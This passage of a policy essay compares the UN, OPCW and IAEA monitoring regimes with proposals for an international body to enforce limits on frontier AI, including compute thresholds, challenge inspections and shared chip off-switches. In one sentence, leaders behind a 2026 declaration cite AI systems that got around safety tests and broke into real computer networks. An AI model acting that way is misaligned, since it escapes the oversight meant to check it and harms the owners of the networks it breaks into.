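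The complaint about permanent sanctions is worth considering, since North Korea's arsenal is widely believed to have grown throughout the years they were in force. But the veto left every sanction in place and removed only the panel that reported on violations, which fits the American explanation better than the Russian one. Green, Gowan and Ungar (2024) report in *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* that the panel stopped work on 30 April after a farewell breakfast with Council diplomats.

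The United States announced that it would look for another way to monitor the sanctions on North Korea (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). In October 2024, eleven governments founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its *Joint Statement on the Report Covering DPRK Cyber and IT Worker Activities* (2025) lists them: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

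The team published its first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, on 29 May 2025, thirteen months after the panel closed. A second, on cyber theft and North Korean IT workers abroad, followed in October. No veto can close the team, but the old panel included Chinese and Russian experts, which made its findings harder to dismiss as one-sided. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members appear to give the new team less authority than a body with a Council mandate. North Korea calls the team's work illegal and says it has nothing to do with the UN, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*.

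### How the OPCW gained the power to name perpetrators

For Syria, Western governments found a replacement inside a treaty body. In June 2018 Britain asked a special session of the OPCW's members to let the organisation's staff identify who had used chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members are to seek consensus on matters of substance and, if they fail, decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. Abstentions do not count, and Russia's vote has the same weight as any other member's. The proposal passed on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, or 77 per cent.

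Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the decision in effect rewrote the treaty. Russia could have blocked a formal amendment, which fails if any member votes against it at the amendment conference. Supporters replied that the Convention already made its members responsible for ensuring compliance, and that an organisation allowed to establish that someone used sarin may also identify who did. The Convention's text does not settle the question. The supporters won the vote, and later that year they also passed the budget for the work, by 99 to 27.

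The new Investigation and Identification Team never gained entry to Syria under President Bashar al-Assad. It worked from interviews, samples, munition fragments and satellite images. By early 2024 it had blamed the Syrian air force for five attacks, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018, and Islamic State for one. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation by 87 votes to 15.

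The OPCW's inspectors could do little on their own beyond gathering evidence and sending it to national prosecutors or to the Security Council, where Russia could veto sanctions. Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and the OPCW's director-general visited Damascus two months later at the new government's invitation. Majority voting had kept the investigation going for six years despite Russia's opposition, but the civil war replaced the government that controlled the inspectors' access.

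### The IAEA in Iran after 2018

The IAEA, which some proposals for governing frontier AI take as their model, has had two kinds of access in Iran. Under a safeguards agreement in force since 1974, Iran must declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. The 2015 nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the EU added much more, including cameras in centrifuge workshops and short-notice visits to places Iran had not declared. Iran accepted limits on its programme in exchange for sanctions relief.

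The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, but IAEA inspectors kept their access for nearly three more years. When Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, the agency could report by how much. Iran stopped applying the deal's additional monitoring measures in February 2021 and had 27 cameras removed in June 2022. The agency could no longer determine how many centrifuges Iran was making, but it could still enter the declared enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and measure the uranium there. Its samples from Fordow in early 2023 contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, close to weapons grade.

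Reduced inspections thus continued under the safeguards agreement for seven years after the powers fell out over the deal, until war interrupted them. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-nation board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. According to the agency's November 2026 report, as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, inspectors stopped work as the attacks began, and the agency pulled all of them out at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

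In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities, including the Tehran research reactor, but not to the bombed sites, according to ABNA's *Grossi*. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November, and a second war began on 28 February 2026.

By late 2026 inspectors had almost no access to Iran's nuclear facilities. In September they visited the Bushehr power plant but no other facility, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported. The IAEA's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. By the agency's usual measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors have never seen a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, but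 the attack prevented a visit planned for the next day, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors would not reach the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Iran has a real grievance, since two states bombed facilities that were under international safeguards, and a detailed inspection report might help them choose future targets. But refusing inspections also leaves Iran unable to prove that it has not moved the uranium towards a weapon. The IAEA says it cannot rule out diversion, which does not mean it has evidence of it.

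In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. It did not need Russia's or China's consent, but the Council's members were already disputing whether any of its sanctions on Iran were in force.

### Snapback, step by step

The negotiators of the 2015 deal had expected trouble of this kind. Western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, without having to get a new resolution past Russia and China. The solution went into Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously, and works as follows:

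1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. A 30-day period begins, during which the Council is to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
3. If the Council adopts that resolution, the relief continues. Any permanent member can veto it.
4. If the 30 days pass without such a resolution, the earlier sanctions return automatically.

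A permanent member can therefore use its veto to bring back the sanctions but not to preserve the relief, just as it can veto an attempt to end a mission with an open-ended mandate. The option to restore sanctions was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025.

In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use the "snapback" provision to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members objected, including Britain, France and Germany, mostly because they no longer regarded the United States as a participant in the deal. The Council's president took no action. The United States announced that the sanctions were back in force, but almost no other country applied them.

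Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the Iran nuclear deal, triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief failed, with four votes in favour and nine against. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief for six months failed by the same vote. Each needed nine votes in favour, so neither would have passed even without a veto. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* gives 27 September as the date the sanctions returned.

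Russia and China say UN sanctions on Iran never came back into force. Russia's delegate argued that the United States had left the nuclear deal, and that the three European governments had lost the right to use snapback by violating the deal themselves. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reported that both countries hold that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October and that the Iranian nuclear file is closed.

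The Europeans had kept some sanctions that the deal required them to lift in 2023, citing Iran's own breaches. But under Resolution 2231, a state can give notice if it "believes" there has been significant non-performance, and the resolution does not require that state to have complied with the deal itself. The argument about expiry also fails if snapback was valid, because the 30 days ended three weeks before 18 October. The European reading is stronger, but no court has ruled on it, and Russia and China can act on their own reading even if it is weaker.

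| What enforcement needed | Whose agreement it took | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions restored in law | Nobody's, once the 30 days had passed | In force for most Council members; void for Russia and China |
| A Council meeting on Iran | Nine votes, with no veto on procedure | Went ahead in March and September |
| A chair for the sanctions committee | All fifteen members | Vacant |
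| Members for the expert panel | All fifteen members | None approved |
| A further year for the panel | Nine votes and no veto | Vetoed on 17 September |

The last three rows describe how sanctions are put into practice. Snapback formally restored the committee and the panel. In April 2026 Russia and China rejected all eight candidates whom the UN Secretariat had proposed for the panel, according to diplomats quoted in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the two countries also opposed an attempt to reactivate the committee on 10 September, a day after the IAEA board's referral. A week later eleven Security Council members voted to extend the panel, which had never had any members, but Russia and China vetoed the extension and the panel closed.

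Mehr News Agency's *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions* reported that Russia's ambassador called the committee itself "illegitimate". Britain's ambassador insisted that the sanctions still bound every UN member. Governments may act on either view. Banks and shipping companies in countries that recognise snapback have to take the asset freezes seriously. But an arms embargo depends most on the states likely to sell Iran arms, and Russia and China are prominent among them.

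France said after the vote that it would study how to enforce the sanctions, and NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* mentions a possible monitoring team outside the UN, like the one for North Korea. In 2015, when all five permanent members still agreed, the drafters of Resolution 2231 could have named a default chair for the committee, let the Secretary-General appoint the experts, and made the panel last until the Council voted to end it. Russia and China might have refused these terms, and the terms would not have made either government stop a shipment.

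### How often international organisations die

The cases so far are famous partly because they went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how long international bodies usually last. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) covers 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23 years. About half of those 218 ended within two decades of their founding.

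She counts an organisation as dead if its members dissolved it, let its treaty expire, merged it into another or replaced it, or if it was inactive for more than ten years. Many of the organisations she counts as dead therefore continued in some form. Successors replaced 61, and 40 merged with others or were absorbed by them. Members dissolved 58, another 48 became inactive, and only four ended because their founding treaty expired. Excluding a few unexplained cases, about 110 organisations, a fifth of all those founded, ended without a formal replacement.

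Treaty bodies rarely end by expiring, but the Syria investigators and the North Korea panel both did. Neither is in her data because she leaves out bodies created by other organisations, which also excludes UNSCOM and UNMOVIC. An earlier study by Shanks and colleagues, which she cites, included such bodies and found that between 1981 and 1992 they ended at a significantly higher rate than organisations founded directly by states.

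Her statistical model compares the risk of death across kinds of organisation. Organisations with global membership survived better than regional ones, and each additional member was associated with a risk about 3 per cent lower, although this may be partly because successful organisations attract members. If organisations that were replaced by a successor are counted as surviving, security organisations faced a risk about 80 per cent higher than economic ones, while technical and scientific organisations faced about half the risk of economic ones. She suggests that political upheaval can entirely end the need for a security organisation, whereas states still need common postal rates after a war. An inspection agency is hard to place in these categories because its laboratories and measurements are technical, but its findings can lead to sanctions or war.

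Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified 70 economic organisations as alive, zombie or dead in each year between 1948 and 2013. An organisation counted as alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded with one another at least as much as their size, distance and other basic features would predict. It counted as a zombie if it was active but its members traded less than predicted, and as dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations omitted it or listed it as inactive. About 52 per cent of the sample was alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

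Gray's 10 per cent and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 39 per cent are compatible because they measure different things in different samples. Gray's figure is a share of organisations observed across many years, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's is the share that had died by a fixed date. Gray's measure is also rough, because members may trade little for reasons that no secretariat could change. She found that organisations did better when their staff had real autonomy and were based in cities where skilled people wanted to live. Nobody has produced comparable figures for inspection bodies, which, unlike trade organisations, need access to sites that a state can lock, such as centrifuge halls.

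International organisations usually survive a member's departure. Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, find that some kinds of withdrawal hasten an organisation's death, but that the exit of a dominant regional power can lead to reform or to countries rejoining. The IAEA kept working after North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also lost nearly all its access in Iran while Iran was still a member.

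All these studies rate an organisation as a whole, and by any of their definitions the IAEA is alive. Its board meets several times a year, and its inspectors work in well over a hundred countries. But between the start of the war in February 2026 and mid-November, the only site they entered in Iran was a power station.

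## Proposals for an international body to enforce rules on frontier AI

No international body has the power to inspect AI data centres or to order a company to stop training a system. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, but neither has the power to compel anyone. Several governments run institutes that test new models, and the European Union enforces its own AI law on companies that do business there. There are proposals for international enforcement, but neither the United States nor China has adopted any of them.

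### What such a body would enforce

Most of the proposals start from computing power, because outsiders can measure it. Building a frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, takes an enormous number of calculations (FLOP) on specialised chips over weeks or months. A compute threshold is a legal limit on that number. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments would rather regulate what a system can do, but they often learn what it can do only after a company has trained or even released it.

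A threshold is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so the proposals add chip registers and inspections of the buildings that house the chips. The strictest proposals also limit research, since a better algorithm can achieve the same result with fewer calculations.

The body could respond to violators by publishing reports, calling for sanctions, cutting off the supply of new chips, switching off existing ones, or authorising force. Publishing a report requires only inspectors and access. Cutting off new chips requires the cooperation of the few countries that make them, and using force requires a government willing to attack.

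### The draft treaty from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published the most detailed proposal in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It contains a treaty of fifteen articles that would halt progress, perhaps for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task. MIRI's researchers wrote the treaty because they expect that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity if companies built it with present methods.

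An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would start with the United States and China as members and could add others. The Council would act only by consensus, so either founding member could block any action. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, checking how their owners use them and deciding which research to restrict. The Council would appoint the technical body's director-general for four years and could recall them at any time. Each Council member could also veto the technical body's decisions.

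The director-general's one independent power would be to immediately change the compute thresholds, the limit on unmonitored chips or the boundaries of restricted research if delay created a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports it in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
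| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

These limits would require AI companies to train new models with less computation than they already use. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the threshold for the proposed ban. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

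The draft treaty would also require any group of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and sales to countries outside the treaty would normally be refused.

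The limit of 16 chips follows from the thresholds. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, a hobbyist with a legal cluster of 16 H100s could reach the monitored range, which starts at 10²² calculations, in about a week. Reaching the banned range, which starts at 10²⁴, would take about two years.

Finding larger illegal clusters is the harder problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. At the same efficiency, 1,000 hidden chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days. The low threshold leaves some margin for undetected runs, since a run just above it would produce a model well behind the frontier, but this margin shrinks as methods improve.

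Historically, better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, training a model as capable as GPT-4 would require less than 10²⁴ FLOP within three years. The draft treaty therefore restricts research on more efficient general-purpose training, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. US and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Work on medical AI, self-driving cars and other narrow uses could continue. The research restrictions would probably be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers can develop a new algorithm.

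### Inspection by consensus, force by one state

Routine monitoring would run continuously at declared sites. A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. Once the Council agreed, the accused state would have 24 hours to grant access. The accused state and the requesting state would both have to approve the inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

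But the Council would have to approve each visit by consensus, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, but under the Convention a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. No state requested one in the Convention's first 25 years, so its stronger rule is also largely untested.

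The draft treaty sets a lower threshold for using force. Under Article XII, any single party with "credible evidence" that someone was breaking the core rules to develop superintelligence could take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, that party would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat had ended. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

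The Council would review the attack only afterwards. If it found the attack unnecessary or disproportionate, it could reprimand the attacker or call for sanctions. Since the Council decides by consensus, a member that had launched the attack could probably block that finding. Under these rules, the United States would need China's permission to send inspectors to a suspected data centre in China, but it could bomb the site without anyone's permission.

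Scher and colleagues include the use of force in the treaty text because they expect governments to act against a threat to their survival whatever a treaty contains. They argue that spelling out the conditions makes the deterrent clearer and may prevent abuse. Their argument is plausible between two nuclear powers, since neither would attack the other lightly, but weaker countries would have less protection against a mistake like the one over Iraq's weapons in 2003.

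The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but few international lawyers would treat a training run as an armed attack. Parties could agree not to object to strikes on one another, but that agreement would not bind a country that never signed.

Countries outside the Council could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council alone would decide the rules. The technical body would test newly trained models to judge whether the thresholds were still low enough. A party could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and could still be attacked if it pursued superintelligence.

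Scher and colleagues state that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. They propose to build towards it in stages, beginning with transparency measures between the United States and China. MIRI's companion essay, *The Coalition* (2025), argues that rivals have often joined forces against an urgent danger and lists seven alliances, from the Greek league against Persia to the campaign against Islamic State. Members of those alliances could mostly see the enemy's army. MIRI concedes that the threat from superintelligence is less clear and not external in the same way, but expects it to become clearer with time.

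The draft may also be going out of date. It focuses on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that just running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement saying their employers believed they were close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, a ban on larger training runs would leave dangerous systems in operation. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on running such systems would require more invasive monitoring.

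### An atomic energy agency for AI

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a more gradual route. National regulators would first require companies to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, protect their models from theft and submit to safety tests. An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national rules and check that governments enforce them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the technology's benefits. It would grow out of cooperation between government testing institutes and eventually inspect data centres.

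The agency would coerce governments mainly through a separate Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. If a government refused inspections, its companies would fall behind as their hardware aged, but it would not face an attack.

Critics object that AI is unlike uranium, because an inspector can weigh nuclear material and seal the container, while anyone can copy a trained model onto a few drives. Belfield's plan avoids part of this problem by regulating chips and data centres, which are physical and expensive. He notes that each dual-use nuclear product on the international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Controlling this hardware is a good answer for models that nobody has trained yet, but it does little about a model that has already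 leaked. Belfield also accepts that his plans lose much of their purpose if developers learn to train frontier systems with far less computing power or across scattered sites.

Another criticism is that an AI agency would matter most in the United States and China, the two countries with the most power to refuse inspection. The nuclear regime mainly checks countries that have promised not to build a bomb, and the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. Belfield's answer is to begin with allies, who would share rules and a joint frontier project led by the United States, and to seek agreements with adversaries later. This would make the agency easier to found, but it would delay the hardest negotiation until the American side has a larger lead and China has more reason to distrust the agency.

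The nuclear regime also took a long time to build. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 1970. Belfield accepts that an AI version could take years or decades, but argues that each step is useful by itself and that governments had already taken the first. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the steps Belfield's plan built on, a 2023 US order that required companies to report their largest training runs.

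If the agency copied the IAEA's voting rules, neither the United States nor China could veto a finding that a country was in breach, but either could still veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. Denying that country chips would not require the Council's approval. It would depend on the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the few other places that control the supply chain, and any of them could weaken it by continuing to sell.

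### Shared off-switches

A third approach would give several governments control over the chips. In their discussion of withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest that US and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, manufacturers could build chips that need regular licences from several governments to keep working. The main text of the draft treaty includes a milder version, under which the Council could remotely disable chips if inspectors could not verify how their owners were using them.

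If chips need every licensing government's approval to keep running, any one of those governments can stop them by refusing, without invading or winning a vote on sanctions. This reverses the usual effect of a veto, which is to block enforcement.

It would also make accidents more likely and blackmail easier. Suppose five governments hold the licences, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing in a given year. If all five must approve, the chance that the chips stop that year is about 23%. If stopping them takes three refusals, it is about 0.1%. These figures assume that governments decide separately, which allies rarely do, but they show how much the voting rule matters. If one government can stop a dangerous project, it can also shut down another country's hospitals and banks if they depend on the same chips.

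Neither power is likely to accept such a switch soon. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked or disabled remotely, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches. The technology is not ready either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that could resist secret tampering by a competent state, with weaker versions possible within months.

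| Coercive step | Who could authorise it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection (Scher and colleagues) | The Executive Council, by consensus | Any Council member |
| Military strike (Scher and colleagues) | Any party to the treaty, alone | Nobody in advance |
| Finding of a breach (agency with IAEA rules) | A majority of the board | No single state |
| UN sanctions after that finding | The Security Council | Any permanent member |
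| Refusal to sell chips (Belfield) | Governments that control supply | A supplier that keeps selling |
| Mutual off-switch | Either power, alone | Nobody |
| Licence that needs every holder's approval | Any holder, by refusing | Nobody |

### Who supported an international body in late 2026

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22.

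The signatories asked companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution within the UN framework that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the idea.

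The signatories' main reason for the declaration was that AI systems had recently got around safety tests and broken into real computer networks. They also cited warnings from scientists and executives that AI development could outpace society's ability to manage it. But the declaration does not bind anyone, create an agency or define the thresholds. An institution that convenes governments is also much weaker than one that can shut down a data centre. The signatories may have chosen the weaker version because more governments could accept it.

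In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed their statement. The signatories argued mainly that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so only a joint arrangement could work.

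The signatories agreed less on what to build. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes one OpenAI researcher who did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. A Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

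In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French President Emmanuel Macron's voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked enforcement power. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts want a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre.

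### The American and Chinese positions

President Trump rejected the idea of an international regulator on 19 November, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly warned that broad international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. He also called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management.

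Trump had given the same reason after his September summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States led China by at least a year and was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The argument from the American lead is serious. A limit on training would hurt the leader more than a country behind it, and inspections could expose American methods to China. Scher and colleagues themselves list the loss of the US lead and the risk of leaked secrets among their treaty's drawbacks. The weakness of Trump's position is that a one-year lead does not protect against an accident in an American laboratory, and it may disappear if China steals the model or catches up.

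The United States also has less need for a new body to deny chips to China because it already restricts exports itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Washington would continue to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* describes a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains that the United States and nine partners, including India, signed four days before Trump's speech. The US government therefore accepts international coordination on chips when it can choose the members and China is not among them.

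China's government sounds more favourable to international governance. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation, and in Shenzhen Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua. These are broad terms that don't commit China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. China also has reasons to avoid a treaty that stopped training now, since it could be left in second place. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

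The two governments have agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents, both announced after the September summit. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent told a meeting in the United States in November that the dialogue would help prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

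The next round was due in November, around the Shenzhen summit, but it is unclear whether officials held a formal session. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed at the summit that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

Scher and colleagues recommend hotlines between the two governments as an early step towards the treaty they propose, so the incident channel fits their plan. The channel would not authorise either side to inspect or stop anything. When the White House announced it, the governments had not set a start date, defined which incidents would trigger a call or decided what information to share, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their companies to report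 serious incidents to the government.

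## Whether an AI enforcement body would depend on the same political support

A body that enforced limits on frontier AI would send few people into danger and would not need helicopters. It would still need legal authority, access to data centres, qualified staff and a budget, and governments would control most of these. How much it depended on their agreement would vary with the government it was trying to restrain.

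Any lesson from peacekeeping for AI enforcement is an inference, because the people who design AI agreements draw mainly on arms control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight treaties or treaty systems, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, and none of them created a force. Scher and colleagues likewise base MIRI's draft treaty largely on nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. Arms control is the closer match in one way, since the parties agree to restrain themselves. Peacekeeping offers more evidence about what happens later, when an international body has to keep working in a country whose government has changed its mind.

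### What each support becomes

| Support | In a peacekeeping force | In an AI body | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | A mandate, usually renewed every year | A treaty with no end date, plus votes on particular inspections and limits | Parties that leave, and council members that vote no |
| Access | Roads, airspace and customs clearance | Data centres, chip factories, records and researchers | The government of the country they are in |
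| People and equipment | Battalions and aircraft | Inspectors, engineers, secure monitoring devices and intelligence | Governments that lend them, and companies that employ the experts |
| Money | Assessed contributions | Assessed contributions | The governments that pay |

The UN Security Council must renew the mandate of the Brigade in Congo every year, but the Brigade's commander does not need a Council vote to attack a particular camp. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, no country could end the treaty by vetoing a renewal, but the United States and China would both have to approve each challenge inspection. The enforcement body would therefore have a more secure legal basis than the Brigade, though its operations would be easier to block.

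A different voting rule would help. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of fifteen, with five seats for the Security Council's permanent members and ten for elected states. A majority could order an inspection, and no member would have a veto. OPCW members used a similar rule to investigate chemical attacks in Syria over Russia's objections. But under this draft, the inspected government could still reject individual inspectors, and it would still control physical access to its sites.

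Data centres are easier to police than militias in a forest because they stay in one place and the largest draw too much power to hide. Inspectors could find them but might still be unable to get in. The IAEA has known the location of Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow for years but has not been able to inspect it since the 2025 war.

Governments would have less reason to recall inspectors than soldiers, because inspectors are rarely killed. But few people are qualified to be inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. The companies under inspection would therefore employ many of the people best qualified to inspect them. MIRI's draft also gives its technical body no intelligence service of its own, so the body would rely on what governments chose to tell it, as UNSCOM did in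 Iraq.

The two drafts differ on what happens if inspectors are withdrawn. MIRI's draft requires both American and Chinese approval for each monitored run, so lawful training in that range would stop if either government recalled its inspectors. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, the agency has thirty days to answer a government's report of a planned run, and silence counts as approval unless the agency asks for more time. An agency that had lost half its staff could therefore approve runs without anyone having read the reports.

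Under MIRI's draft, the members of its council pay for the regular budget. At first these are the United States and China, the two governments with the largest unpaid peacekeeping bills. The other draft spreads the cost across all parties, on a scale derived from the UN's. The sums needed might be small compared with the industry's spending. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100 chips, a cluster of 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion, so a 1 per cent charge on that purchase would raise $31 million. UNMOVIC, the UN inspection body for Iraq, drew its funds from Iraqi oil revenue, so it did not have to wait for members to pay their dues. A charge on chips could give an AI agency some of the same independence, as long as the governments that collected it handed the money over.

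### When the host is also the sponsor

The Brigade lost different kinds of support at different times, partly because different governments controlled them. When Congo's president asked for a faster withdrawal in 2023, the Council still held the mandate and other states still supplied troops. When the United States stopped paying, Congo still wanted the mission. Under an AI treaty like MIRI's, the United States would be a host, a founder with a veto, a source of inspectors and one of two main funders. Either the United States or China could withdraw all four kinds of support with a single decision.

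Scher and colleagues describe these two countries as the centres of most frontier AI development, so the body could not do its main job without them. The record of earlier inspectors is discouraging. Russia voted for the expert panel on North Korea for years, then ended it after the panel began to report on Russia's violations. No enforcement force has ever had a mandate to coerce a permanent member of the Security Council, and any permanent member could veto such a mandate.

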